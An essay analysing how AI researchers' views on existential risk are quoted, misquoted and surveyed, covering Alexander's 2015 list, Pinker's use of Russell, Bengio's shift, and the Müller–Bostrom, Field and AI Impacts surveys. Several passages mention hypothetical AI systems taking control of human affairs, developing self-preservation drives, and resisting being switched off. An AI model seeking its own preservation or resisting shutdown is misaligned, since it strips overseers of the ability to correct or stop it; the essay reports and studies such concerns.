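At a meeting where remarks were not for attribution, Stuart Russell, who heads Alexander's list, guessed that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. He stressed that this was "strictly off the record". Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* includes a passage from his memoir of the episode, in which he recalls that the Daily Telegraph ran his remarks less than two hours later with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots, although he had been talking about timing.

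### The 2015 list, entry by entry

Alexander gave a source for nearly every passage he cited on Slate Star Codex, so readers can see what kind of evidence each entry contains.

| Person | Where the cited words come from | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | His website and an essay | A danger, possibly to the whole species |
| McAllester | His blog, a newspaper and someone's account of a chat | Prudence about later, more capable systems |
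| Moravec | Amazon's description of his book | Machines replacing people, which he welcomes |
| Legg | His dissertation and an interview | A danger that preparation might avert |
| Omohundro | A research paper | Potentially dangerous drives in advanced AI |
| Shanahan | Amazon's blurb for a forthcoming book | A threat and an opportunity, in the publisher's words |
| Hutter | A paper on the singularity | Ever faster machine minds, with little about danger |
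| Schmidhuber | A book and a Reddit answer | Mild agreement with Russell |
| Sutton | Fragments of a talk and a line from a Glenn Beck book | Loss of control, for which society should prepare |
| Davison | His website | Superhuman AI, with little about danger |
| Turing | A lecture | Machines taking control, if thinking machines are possible |
| Good | An essay | An intelligence explosion |

Russell's entry is the most faithful. His 2015 essay for the website Edge contains Alexander's excerpt word for word, including the phrase "species-ending problems". Alexander stopped before Russell calls the problem hard in practice but gives several "reasons for optimism". Someone who read only the excerpt would correctly conclude that Russell saw a danger, but would not learn that he thought the problem could be solved. Russell made the same case a month before the list appeared, in Quanta Magazine's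 *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), where he said the most convincing argument was that a system might be extremely good at pursuing a goal that wasn't quite right.

Alexander also quoted Russell's remark that senior people who had never voiced concern in public were privately taking the issue seriously. The remark is good evidence of what Russell believed about his colleagues, but it is hearsay about their actual views and includes no names or numbers.

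The evidence on David McAllester is more mixed. The most alarming words, "incredibly dangerous scenario", come from a newspaper article that otherwise paraphrases him. On his blog, he wrote that nobody can really predict when human-level AI will come, that it seemed prudent to consider how to make it friendly, and that its early stages would be safe and useful for experiments. The blog supports the claim that he took the problem seriously, but he sounds less frightened there than in the newspaper article.

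Alexander added that McAllester had chaired a group on long-term control at a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, but didn't mention what the panel concluded. The panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control in its 2009 findings, which Yampolskiy (2021) quotes in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who worries about AI risk and quotes the panel to criticise it, so he had no reason to make it sound reassuring. McAllester may have dissented, but his attendance doesn't show that he was worried.

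The entries for Hans Moravec and Murray Shanahan consist entirely of publishers' blurbs. Shanahan's book was not due out until August 2015, three months after the list was published, so readers could not check the blurb against it. Publishers have a commercial incentive to promise an "existential threat". Moravec's blurb is less of a problem, because Alexander kept the part saying that Moravec embraces a future in which machines rule.

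For Richard Sutton's entry, Alexander took six short fragments of a talk and connected them in his own words. Sutton expected AI systems that would not be under human control, and wanted legal, political and cultural arrangements to ensure that this "works out well". He also warned that making superintelligent slaves would create superintelligent adversaries. This warning sounds as much like an objection to controlling such machines as a fear of losing control of them, and the fragments are too short to show which he meant. The entry's line from the Glenn Beck book concerns only timing.

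Marcus Hutter's passage is mainly about speed. In his default scenario, a society of software minds runs on ever faster computers. People outside would see those minds think faster and faster, but the minds would not necessarily become more intelligent. Hutter comes closest to a warning when he says that the value of an individual life would suddenly drop in such a society. Alexander's excerpt shows that Hutter took the singularity seriously, but gives little evidence that he feared it.

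When a Reddit user asked Jürgen Schmidhuber about AI risk, he replied that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". He then discussed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change serves its original goal. He thought that its builders would have a chance to set it on the right path at the start, but that other people could build rivals with different goals, and competition would favour some goals over others. He had evidently thought about the problem and was not merely being polite, but one mild endorsement falls short of the "multiple strong statements" Alexander required.

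Alexander included Andrew Davison's statement that he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp", which does not rule out ordinary optimism. Alexander also kept the remark that Davison was trying to state facts and offer few opinions.

The two historical entries contain small errors. Alexander attributed Turing's words to a talk called "Can Digital Machines Think?", but they come from a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. The error does not change the meaning, because Alexander kept Turing's opening supposition, "for the sake of argument", that such machines are possible.

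Alexander's cut changes the meaning of I. J. Good's sentence. He ended the quotation where Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make. In Good's 1965 essay, the sentence continues with a condition, that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. That condition is the only part of the sentence about danger, and including it would have helped Alexander's case.

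Russell, McAllester, Shane Legg and Steve Omohundro warned of danger in their own words, and so did Good when his sentence is quoted in full. That is enough to show that some serious researchers were worried. Alexander seldom misrepresented anyone, partly because his criteria included people who merely expected a singularity. But citing his list as "twelve researchers who are worried about AI risk" would badly misrepresent Moravec and go well beyond the evidence on Hutter and Davison.

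### LeCun and Horvitz as sceptics

Journalists had also simplified the views of researchers on the other side. One article about Eric Horvitz of Microsoft carried the headline that out-of-control AI would not kill us. In a longer interview with the American radio network NPR, which Alexander quoted, Horvitz was less categorical. The reporter said Horvitz had compared expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to a machine takeover with expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. But when asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, Horvitz answered "Well, no" and said he had mixed feelings.

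Yann LeCun called questions about the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". When asked to clarify, he proposed ethics panels for AI, like those set up for biology in the 1970s and 1980s before genetic engineering was widely used. Quoting only the science fiction remark would have hidden that he wanted people to start thinking about precautions.

Alexander then overcorrected by writing that the position Horvitz described was "pretty much the same" as that of many of the most zealous people worried about AI risk. But Horvitz had been talking about preparation, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about the danger. Alexander also gave no date for the NPR interview, so readers couldn't tell whether it came before or after Horvitz's more dismissive remarks.

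LeCun's later statements were firmly sceptical of AI risk. AI Impacts quotes him in 2018 as saying that the desire to take over the world is correlated with testosterone, not intelligence. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI never needed to evolve, so it did not develop a survival instinct that would make it want to dominate others. In a 2019 discussion with Russell and Yoshua Bengio, LeCun expected mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings, but disagreed that there was a high risk of accidentally building something that threatened humanity's existence. In April 2023 he called the proposed pause in training large AI systems a new wave of "obscurantism" and said he favoured regulating products but not research.

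A researcher's support for caution is weak evidence that they fear extinction. In 2018 Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, thought the chance of AI escaping control anytime soon was "pretty low", though not zero. He was more worried that people were giving machines more and more power without knowing how to solve near-term cybersecurity threats. He signed the call for a pause in March 2023, but a writer could not infer from this alone that he had come to expect extinction, because he already had other reasons to want AI companies to slow down.

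### Pinker's use of Russell

The clearest misclassification came from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought the danger was overblown. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* has a chapter on threats to humanity's existence. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from the book, he writes that "most experts in artificial intelligence" are not worried about a disaster caused by AI. He then quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building "bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. Pinker takes this to mean that safety is a normal part of engineering and will be in AI too.

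Torres (2019), in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, reported that the book also names Russell among "AI experts who are publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. When Torres, who studies threats to humanity's survival, asked Russell about this, Russell replied that he had seen the passage and agreed that it was "an incorrect characterization". Chace, in *Book review*, noticed the same error and presumed it was a mistake rather than mischief.

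Pinker defended the listing in an email, which the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog Why Evolution Is True as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Pinker granted that Russell worries about poorly designed AI, but pointed out that the same essay gives "reasons for optimism" and lists five ways of managing the risk. He thought these showed that the apocalyptic fears were ill-conceived to begin with. In his view, people like Russell imagine an outlandish machine without obvious safeguards and then announce that safeguards are needed. He argued that even his food processor has a safety guard, so nobody would build a machine whose only goal was making paperclips.

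In the essay on Edge, Russell does give five reasons for optimism: there is plenty of data on how people behave and what they approve of; machines can share what they learn about human values; companies have an economic incentive to solve the problem; the problem doesn't seem inherently harder than learning how the rest of the world works; and a cautious machine, unsure what people want, could consult them before doing anything serious. These are reasons to expect research on the problem to succeed. Russell introduces them after writing that such research is "well worth pursuing", and he ends by calling for a change in the goals of AI.

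Pinker infers from Russell's reasons that engineers would add the safeguards anyway. He may be right, but Russell did not draw that conclusion, and thinking that a risk can be averted does not make someone a sceptic about it.

The remark about bridges is harder to judge, because it could describe how engineers work or how AI researchers ought to work. Russell's other statements favour the second reading. On his website he compared AI to nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as one of their main problems, and predicted that safety would become central to AI "as the field matures". He told Quanta Magazine that when he wrote the first edition of his textbook, published in 1994, people in AI had not seemed to think much about what would happen if they succeeded. He is therefore unlikely to have meant the remark as reassurance about the field's existing habits.

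Russell's worry was not hard to find. In 2014 he and Pinker both responded to *The Myth Of AI*, an essay on Edge by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Russell's response opened with the physicist Leo Szilard's memory of demonstrating uranium fission and going home convinced that the world was headed for grief. Pablo Stafforini's website now lists that response, *Of myths and moonshine*, with an abstract that summarises Lanier's argument instead, including the claim that talk of existential threats is a distraction. Anyone who relied on the abstract would again mistake Russell for a sceptic.

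Torres also challenged other quotations, which Pinker defended as "apt sayings" that he could just as easily have put in his own words. Pinker said he had not attributed any position to their authors. One was a sentence by the political economist Eric Zencey about the seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking. Zencey told Torres that the quotation was "accurate but taken completely out of context", because people use it to suggest that he dismisses the idea of an ecological apocalypse. But he also told Pinker that he had cautioned against the seductiveness of such thinking, adding that this "doesn't make it wrong".

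Pinker's quotation of Zencey is a borderline case of quoting out of context. The sentence means the same thing in Pinker's book as in the original 1988 essay, but a reader who sees it in a passage about failed prophets of doom could easily assume that Zencey agreed with Pinker.

The case of Kai Bird is clearer. Bird wrote in a New York Times review that certain grim facts should lead any reasonable person to conclude that "humanity is screwed". He was writing about nuclear weapons, but Pinker used the line in a discussion of catastrophic risks in general. Bird told Torres that he had not meant that Armageddon was inevitable. Pinker called his use of the line an irreverent transition and said he had never claimed that Bird agreed with him.

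The defence can't justify including Russell, because listing someone among sceptics attributes scepticism to them. But removing Russell from the list does not refute Pinker's claim about most experts. Pinker also cited a survey, and whether he was right about the field depends on that kind of evidence.

Pinker and Russell agreed on a good deal when they later talked in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Both thought deep learning was not enough for general intelligence, and Russell predicted that researchers would "hit a wall" unless they brought back other ideas from AI. His prediction is about what one technique can do, not whether more capable systems would be safe, but a writer could quote it out of context to make him sound like a sceptic again. Russell had already answered his sceptical colleagues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't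 Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible*. More recently, in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, he said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

### Bengio and the date of a quotation

Bengio is the best example of why a quotation needs a date. In 2015 Popular Science could fairly present him as unworried, and that year LeCun cited him for the view that there was "quite a bit of time" to prepare. His 2018 dismissal of runaway superintelligence, which AI Impacts reproduces, was consistent with this. He thought it was fine for some people to study the question, but said such scenarios were "not compatible with how we build AI right now".

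Bengio limited that judgement to the science as it then stood and what he could foresee from it. A writer who used it in 2023 would have been applying it to systems that did not exist when he spoke. In 2018 he argued from what the methods of the time could do, but by May 2023 he was treating experts' disagreement as a reason for caution. In October 2025, commenting on a public statement about superintelligence, he expected the most advanced systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

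Because Bengio changed his mind, it is wrong to quote what he said in 2018 as evidence that he is a sceptic now, or to cite what he said in 2023 as proof that Popular Science misrepresented him in 2015. It would also be wrong for a collection covering the whole period to count him twice, once among the sceptics and once among the worried.

Russell's older statements are a better guide to his current views than Bengio's are. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, Russell has called AI both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s. An undated quotation from him on whether AI is dangerous would therefore probably still reflect his view, while one from Bengio might be the opposite of what he now thinks. A reader who doesn't already know their histories can't tell from the quotations alone which one might be out of date.

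## Whether the quoted researchers are more theoretical than their colleagues

A critic could accept that every quotation on Alexander's list is accurate and up to date, and still argue that the researchers quoted are unusual in their field and that people who build AI know better than to worry. The first premise of this objection is that most of the researchers quoted are theorists.

"Theorist" can mean someone who proves that a learning algorithm will eventually find the right answer, or someone who reasons about machines that nobody has built. Critics of the warnings usually mean the second kind, but many of those people have also built things.

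### What the ten contemporary researchers worked on

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander described the work of everyone on his list. He wanted them to look distinguished, but he named enough specific inventions and subjects that the ten contemporary researchers can be roughly classified.

| Researcher | Work that Alexander mentioned | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter | Sequence prediction, complexity theory, reinforcement learning, some computer vision | Mostly theory |
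| Legg | A dissertation on machine superintelligence; co-founded DeepMind | Theory, then a company that builds systems |
| Schmidhuber | Advanced neural networks, evolutionary robotics, the Gödel machine | Theory and systems |
| Omohundro | Lip-reading, machine vision and a parallel programming language; later a paper on the drives of advanced AI | Systems, then theory |
| Shanahan | Robotics, logic, computational neuroscience, philosophy of mind | Mixed |
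| McAllester | Automated reasoning, planning, machine learning; influenced the algorithms of the chess computer Deep Blue | Mixed |
| Russell | Co-wrote the classic textbook on the whole field | Mixed |
| Sutton | Temporal difference learning, in which a program learns from changes in its own predictions | A widely used method |
| Moravec | A much-cited way for mobile robots to combine sensor readings; founded an industrial robotics company | Systems |
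| Davison | MonoSLAM, which tracks a moving camera while mapping its surroundings | Systems |

The charge fits Hutter, Legg and Schmidhuber best. All three have written about intelligence in its most general form: Hutter in his work on AIXI, Schmidhuber in his work on the Gödel machine, and Legg in a dissertation that defines a superintelligent machine by its ability to achieve a vast range of goals in many environments. All three also have ties to the same institute in Lugano. But Legg later co-founded one of the most successful companies in the field, and Alexander credited Schmidhuber with some of the most advanced neural networks in the world. Of the ten, only Hutter fits the label "theorist" without much qualification.

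Davison, Moravec and Sutton are clear counterexamples because other researchers and engineers use what they made, so the charge does not hold for the list as a whole.

The objection that the quoted researchers are more theoretical than their colleagues has more force against those who expressed worry. None of the four who clearly warned of danger (Russell, McAllester, Legg and Omohundro) was best known for a working system. A critic could fairly say that the system builders on Alexander's list mostly expected very powerful AI, while the people who feared it leaned towards theory.

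Four people are too few to support a general rule, though. The premise also depends on a comparison with the quoted researchers' colleagues, and neither Alexander nor his critics checked how theoretical the average AI professor was in 2015. Many professors publish proofs and algorithms and never build a product.

### One questionnaire, four groups

A better test is to ask theorists and technical researchers the same question, as Müller and Bostrom did in the poll that Alexander cited. They sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the full results. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked respondents to assume that it would exist at some point. Respondents divided 100 percent among five possible long-run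 effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean chance of "extremely bad" | Mean chance of "extremely good" | Median year for a 50% chance of such a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% | 17% | 2048 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% | 28% | 2040 |
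| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 6% | 31% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 8% | 20% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 18% | 24% | 2040 |

Müller and Bostrom call the two conference groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical", and describe the difference between them as notable. Averaged across respondents, the theoretical groups put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 22 percent and the technical groups at about 7 percent. This is the best evidence for the critics' premise, because researchers with different backgrounds gave very different answers to the same question at about the same time.

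It also undermines the pooled figure of 18 percent. About two-thirds of the answers (115 of 170) came from the conference groups, whose members had attended events that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the pooled figure to about 12 percent. This assumes that people who did not reply held similar views to those who did, and a follow-up of non-respondents was too small to settle that.

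All these figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, so the typical respondent in every group may have given a lower figure than the one in the table. The rest of the survey's main results are medians.

The labels are a bigger problem. Müller and Bostrom write that the "vast majority" of participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence do technical work. These participants differ from most AI researchers because they are committed to building AI with general abilities, while most work on narrower problems. If their group counts as technical, the gap almost disappears, with a mean of 18 percent for theorists and about 17 percent for technical researchers.

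That regrouping hides a large difference between technical researchers who were committed to general AI (24 percent) and those who mostly were not (7 percent). Other answers suggest that this commitment matters. The general AI group gave a median 90 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level, while the most-cited authors gave 50 percent. The general AI group thought the arrival of such machines would matter enormously, for good or bad, and put 52 percent of their probability on the two extreme outcomes, compared with 28 percent among the most-cited authors.

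Forty-six percent of them also thought that whole brain emulation, copying a human brain in software, might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, compared with none of the most-cited authors.

But commitment to general AI can't easily explain the answers of the philosophy and theory group. According to Müller and Bostrom, its members mostly do no technical work and often distrust large claims about easy progress in AI. They still put the chance of catastrophe at 18 percent, more than twice the technical figure. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence was only two years earlier than that of the most-cited authors, so a belief that it was much closer doesn't explain their greater worry. Something about theory, or about the people who attend conferences on it, seems to go with worry even among those sceptical of the technology.

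The theoretical groups included more computer scientists than philosophers. Of the 170 respondents, 107 gave computer science as their home discipline and 20 gave philosophy. Even if all 55 technical respondents were computer scientists, at least 52 of the 115 respondents in the theoretical groups were too.

Concern among people close to the technology is also much older than this survey. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. He asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming, according to his brief account, which Müller and Bostrom quote.

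### People who build AI and people who study the risk

Even if theorists do worry more, that isn't necessarily a reason to discount their worry, because they might know something that builders don't. Yampolskiy makes this argument by analogy. He says that AI researchers are usually experts in one branch of AI, and that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

The analogy is partly right, because knowing how to make a program work is different from knowing how it might fail under attack. But a security expert can demonstrate expertise by breaking into a system, and there is no comparable test for expertise about human extinction. Researchers can test some of the underlying claims, such as whether an AI system will resist being switched off in an experiment, but they still have to rely on argument to get from those results to a probability of catastrophe.

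Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out whether some researchers were unworried about AI risk because they had not encountered the arguments for it. Field emailed about 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and a tenth were safety researchers.

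Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Every respondent knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, and nearly all knew something about logistic regression, a basic statistical method. They were less familiar with the other six ideas.

| Idea | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
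| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
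| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing how variables depend on each other | 41% |

Field describes the gap in knowledge of AI safety as "striking", but the comparison depends heavily on which ideas the survey listed. More respondents knew something about the alignment problem than about empirical risk minimisation, a standard part of machine learning theory. Coherent extrapolated volition is a very specialised proposal, and a researcher could think carefully about AI risk without having heard of it.

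Researchers can also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63 percent knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what the theory predicts.

Familiarity with safety ideas was weakly associated with concern. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.30 with agreeing that people "can always just turn off" misbehaving AI and −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring these figures shows that knowing about the concept accounts for about 9 percent and 5 percent of the variation in those answers. It had almost no correlation (0.09) with the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field nevertheless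 concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern, which overstates these results.

The safety researchers may account for part of the correlation. They knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so even a few of them could produce a correlation in a sample of 111. When asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The critics would expect academics to score lower than people in industry, but this gap could easily be chance because only 18 respondents worked in industry.

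Field's results give the critics some further support. Concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the ordinary machine learning ideas. People who knew more about Markov random fields were more likely to agree that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

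These correlations don't show what caused what. Reading about AI safety may make people worry, or people who already worry may read about it. Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading changes opinions. Each respondent read one of four texts chosen at random: Russell's reply to Lanier, two other warnings about technology, or a news article that didn't mention extinction. The changes in opinion were small and could not be distinguished from chance. A short excerpt is a weak test of what months of study might do, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them.

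The answers also show that simply dividing researchers into worried and unworried can be misleading. In Field's sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, and a writer could accurately quote any of them on either side.

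People who work on these risks full-time give much higher estimates than Müller and Bostrom's technical groups did. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent.

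These figures do not measure what AI researchers think. The organisers invited people because they worked on existential risk, and few people would do that if they thought the risk was negligible. The question also covered every cause of extinction, not just AI, and some respondents distinguished sharply between its two outcomes, extinction and disempowerment. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

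The leaders also disagreed with each other. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and the middle half fell between 14 and 50 percent. Anyone who defers to people who study the risk would still have to choose which of them to believe.

### The comparison with philosophers of religion

Specialists can differ from the rest of their profession. In one survey of philosophers, 72.3 percent of those who specialised in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, lists two more surveys with similar gaps. Someone who consulted only the specialists would wrongly conclude that most philosophers are theists.

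One response is that the specialists are the people to ask. The blog essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* objects to the popular inference that the case for God must be weak because about 67 percent of philosophers accept or lean towards atheism. It argues that the relevant experts are philosophers of religion. The parallel argument about AI is that the opinions of people who study the risk should count for more than those of researchers who have never looked into it.

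The usual reply is that believers are more likely to choose philosophy of religion. De Cruz tested this by asking philosophers of religion about their careers, and analysed 139 responses. When asked why they had specialised in the field, 36 percent mentioned their religious identity or experience, 33 percent an interest in the philosophical questions, and 11 percent their upbringing. Only 7 percent said they wanted to defend or spread their views.

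De Cruz also asked whether the respondents' beliefs had changed. Seventeen had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, often as undergraduates, and thirteen had gone the other way. Without these changes, the sample would have had about four more believers, so studying the subject did not produce the theist majority. The respondents volunteered and described their own histories, so these numbers are rough, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion.

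Specialists in the study also learned from their subject. One respondent lost his faith while reading David Hume's *Dialogues*, and another began as an atheist and slowly came to find the arguments for God more persuasive. About a sixth said their beliefs had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and a similar share said their beliefs had become less extreme. A philosopher of religion who can explain why an argument fails is worth listening to, whatever drew them to the field. The share of specialists who believe in God is much weaker evidence, because it mostly reflects who entered the field.

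The comparison with AI safety is imperfect, because many philosophers of religion grew up with a faith, whereas few AI researchers grew up with a view on AI risk. Most people who study the risk must have been persuaded at some point, even if only by a book they read before choosing a career. De Cruz's method would work here too, with a survey of what safety researchers thought before they began and how their estimates had changed since. The survey would also need to include people who had left the field, because those who stopped worrying are the most likely to have gone. Without such evidence, the high estimates from the February 2026 meeting could reflect either what its attendees had learned or who had chosen to do this work.

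### Biased or ignorant

The same suspicion applies to people who build AI, since enthusiasm may have drawn them to the field. Nearly everyone with an opinion on AI risk can then be accused of bias because they work on AI or its risks, or of ignorance because they don't.

Critics who had dismissed Hawking and Gates as outsiders could not fairly dismiss AI researchers for being insiders. Alexander pointed out this inconsistency in his reply to Harald K on Slate Star Codex, saying that accepting both complaints leaves no one to trust.

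Steve Johnson, the commenter who answered that both complaints could be true, doubted that anyone could be an expert on AI when nobody had defined intelligence. But he trusted researchers who had produced working AI far more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he thought produced only speculation.

Johnson was right that there need not be anyone who is both knowledgeable and impartial. But another commenter pointed out that if trusting people means giving weight to their opinions, then giving no weight to anyone else's opinion amounts to trusting oneself completely. A reader who dismisses researchers as biased and outsiders as ignorant still has an opinion about AI risk, but it now rests only on their own judgement, and they are probably biased and ignorant too.

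Bias and ignorance weaken testimony in different ways, as the ratio that Goldman uses for rival experts shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety researcher would have a 95 percent chance of warning of danger if AI were dangerous and an 80 percent chance if it were safe. The warning would have a weight of 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. But if the same researcher said that AI was safe, the weight in favour of safety would be 0.2 ÷ 0.05, or 4. An ignorant person would be equally likely to warn in either case, so their opinion would have a weight of 1 whatever they said.

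Bias therefore makes testimony less informative when the testimony agrees with it, and can make testimony more informative when the two conflict. A builder reluctant to think badly of the technology might have a 40 percent chance of warning if AI were dangerous and a 10 percent chance if it were safe, which would give the builder's warning a weight of 4. The testimony that deserves the most attention comes from people who know the subject and say what their background gave them reason not to say.

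### Warnings from people who built the technology

From 2023, some of the most prominent builders of AI systems issued such warnings. Field names Hinton and Bengio among those who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist at the time, co-wrote a July 2023 announcement that said superintelligence could lead to human extinction. By 2026, staff at the leading AI laboratories were also issuing public warnings.

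Company employees have mixed interests, but this is less of a problem with Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and with Bengio, who worked at a university and had earlier dismissed the idea.

The claim that only theorists worry about AI risk was already too strong in 2015, and it has been untenable since 2023. The weaker claim that theorists worry more on average is still plausible. Müller and Bostrom's results support it, subject to the complication about general AI, and a few famous exceptions can't refute a claim about averages. Those exceptions also don't show that building AI leads people to worry. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of work, but Field cites him as a researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero.

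## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Hinton and LeCun disagree, and surveys can show how many of their colleagues are closer to each. Surveys are also the main evidence on whether most of the field disagrees with the worried researchers whom writers quote.

Surveys of AI researchers have produced results that seem to conflict, largely because they asked different questions. In one survey that asked for a probability, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome like human extinction. In another that asked researchers to choose their biggest worry, about 3 percent named such an outcome. Other researchers were asked when powerful AI would arrive or how fast they wanted it to advance.

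All but one of these surveys took place before the advances of 2026. The exception was in the news in November 2026. Researchers answered a University College London (UCL) survey in June and July 2024, although its main paper did not come out until March 2026. Tech Brew (2025) reported some of its results in April 2025.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. In 2016 and 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take part. In 2023 they also invited researchers who had published at three more conferences and in a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016.

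All three rounds included a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, which respondents had to assume would exist at some point. It was defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, which required machines to match a typical person in most professions. Respondents divided 100 percent among five possible effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

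In 2022 and 2023, each respondent also received one of several questions that dealt with extinction more directly. In one version, respondents estimated how likely it was that advances in AI would either wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Another covered the same outcomes, but only if they resulted from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A version added in 2023 covered AI advances in general, but only over the next 100 years.

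| Year | Outcome | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Extremely bad in the long run | About 350 in the whole survey | 5% | – |
| 2019 | Extremely bad in the long run | 524 in the whole survey | 2% | – |
| 2022 | Extremely bad in the long run | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| 2023 | Extremely bad in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | – |
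| 2022 | The same, from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | – |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 2023 | The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The 2019 figure comes from a separate survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. Its respondents were a similar group, but their figure was less than half as high, which is a reason not to treat 5 percent as settled.

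The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. The share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance also fell, from 48 to 38 percent.

Across the four questions asked in 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome comparable to extinction, while 42 percent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome below 5 percent. Neither "most AI researchers expect catastrophe" nor "only a few are worried" fits these answers.

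In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48 percent of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

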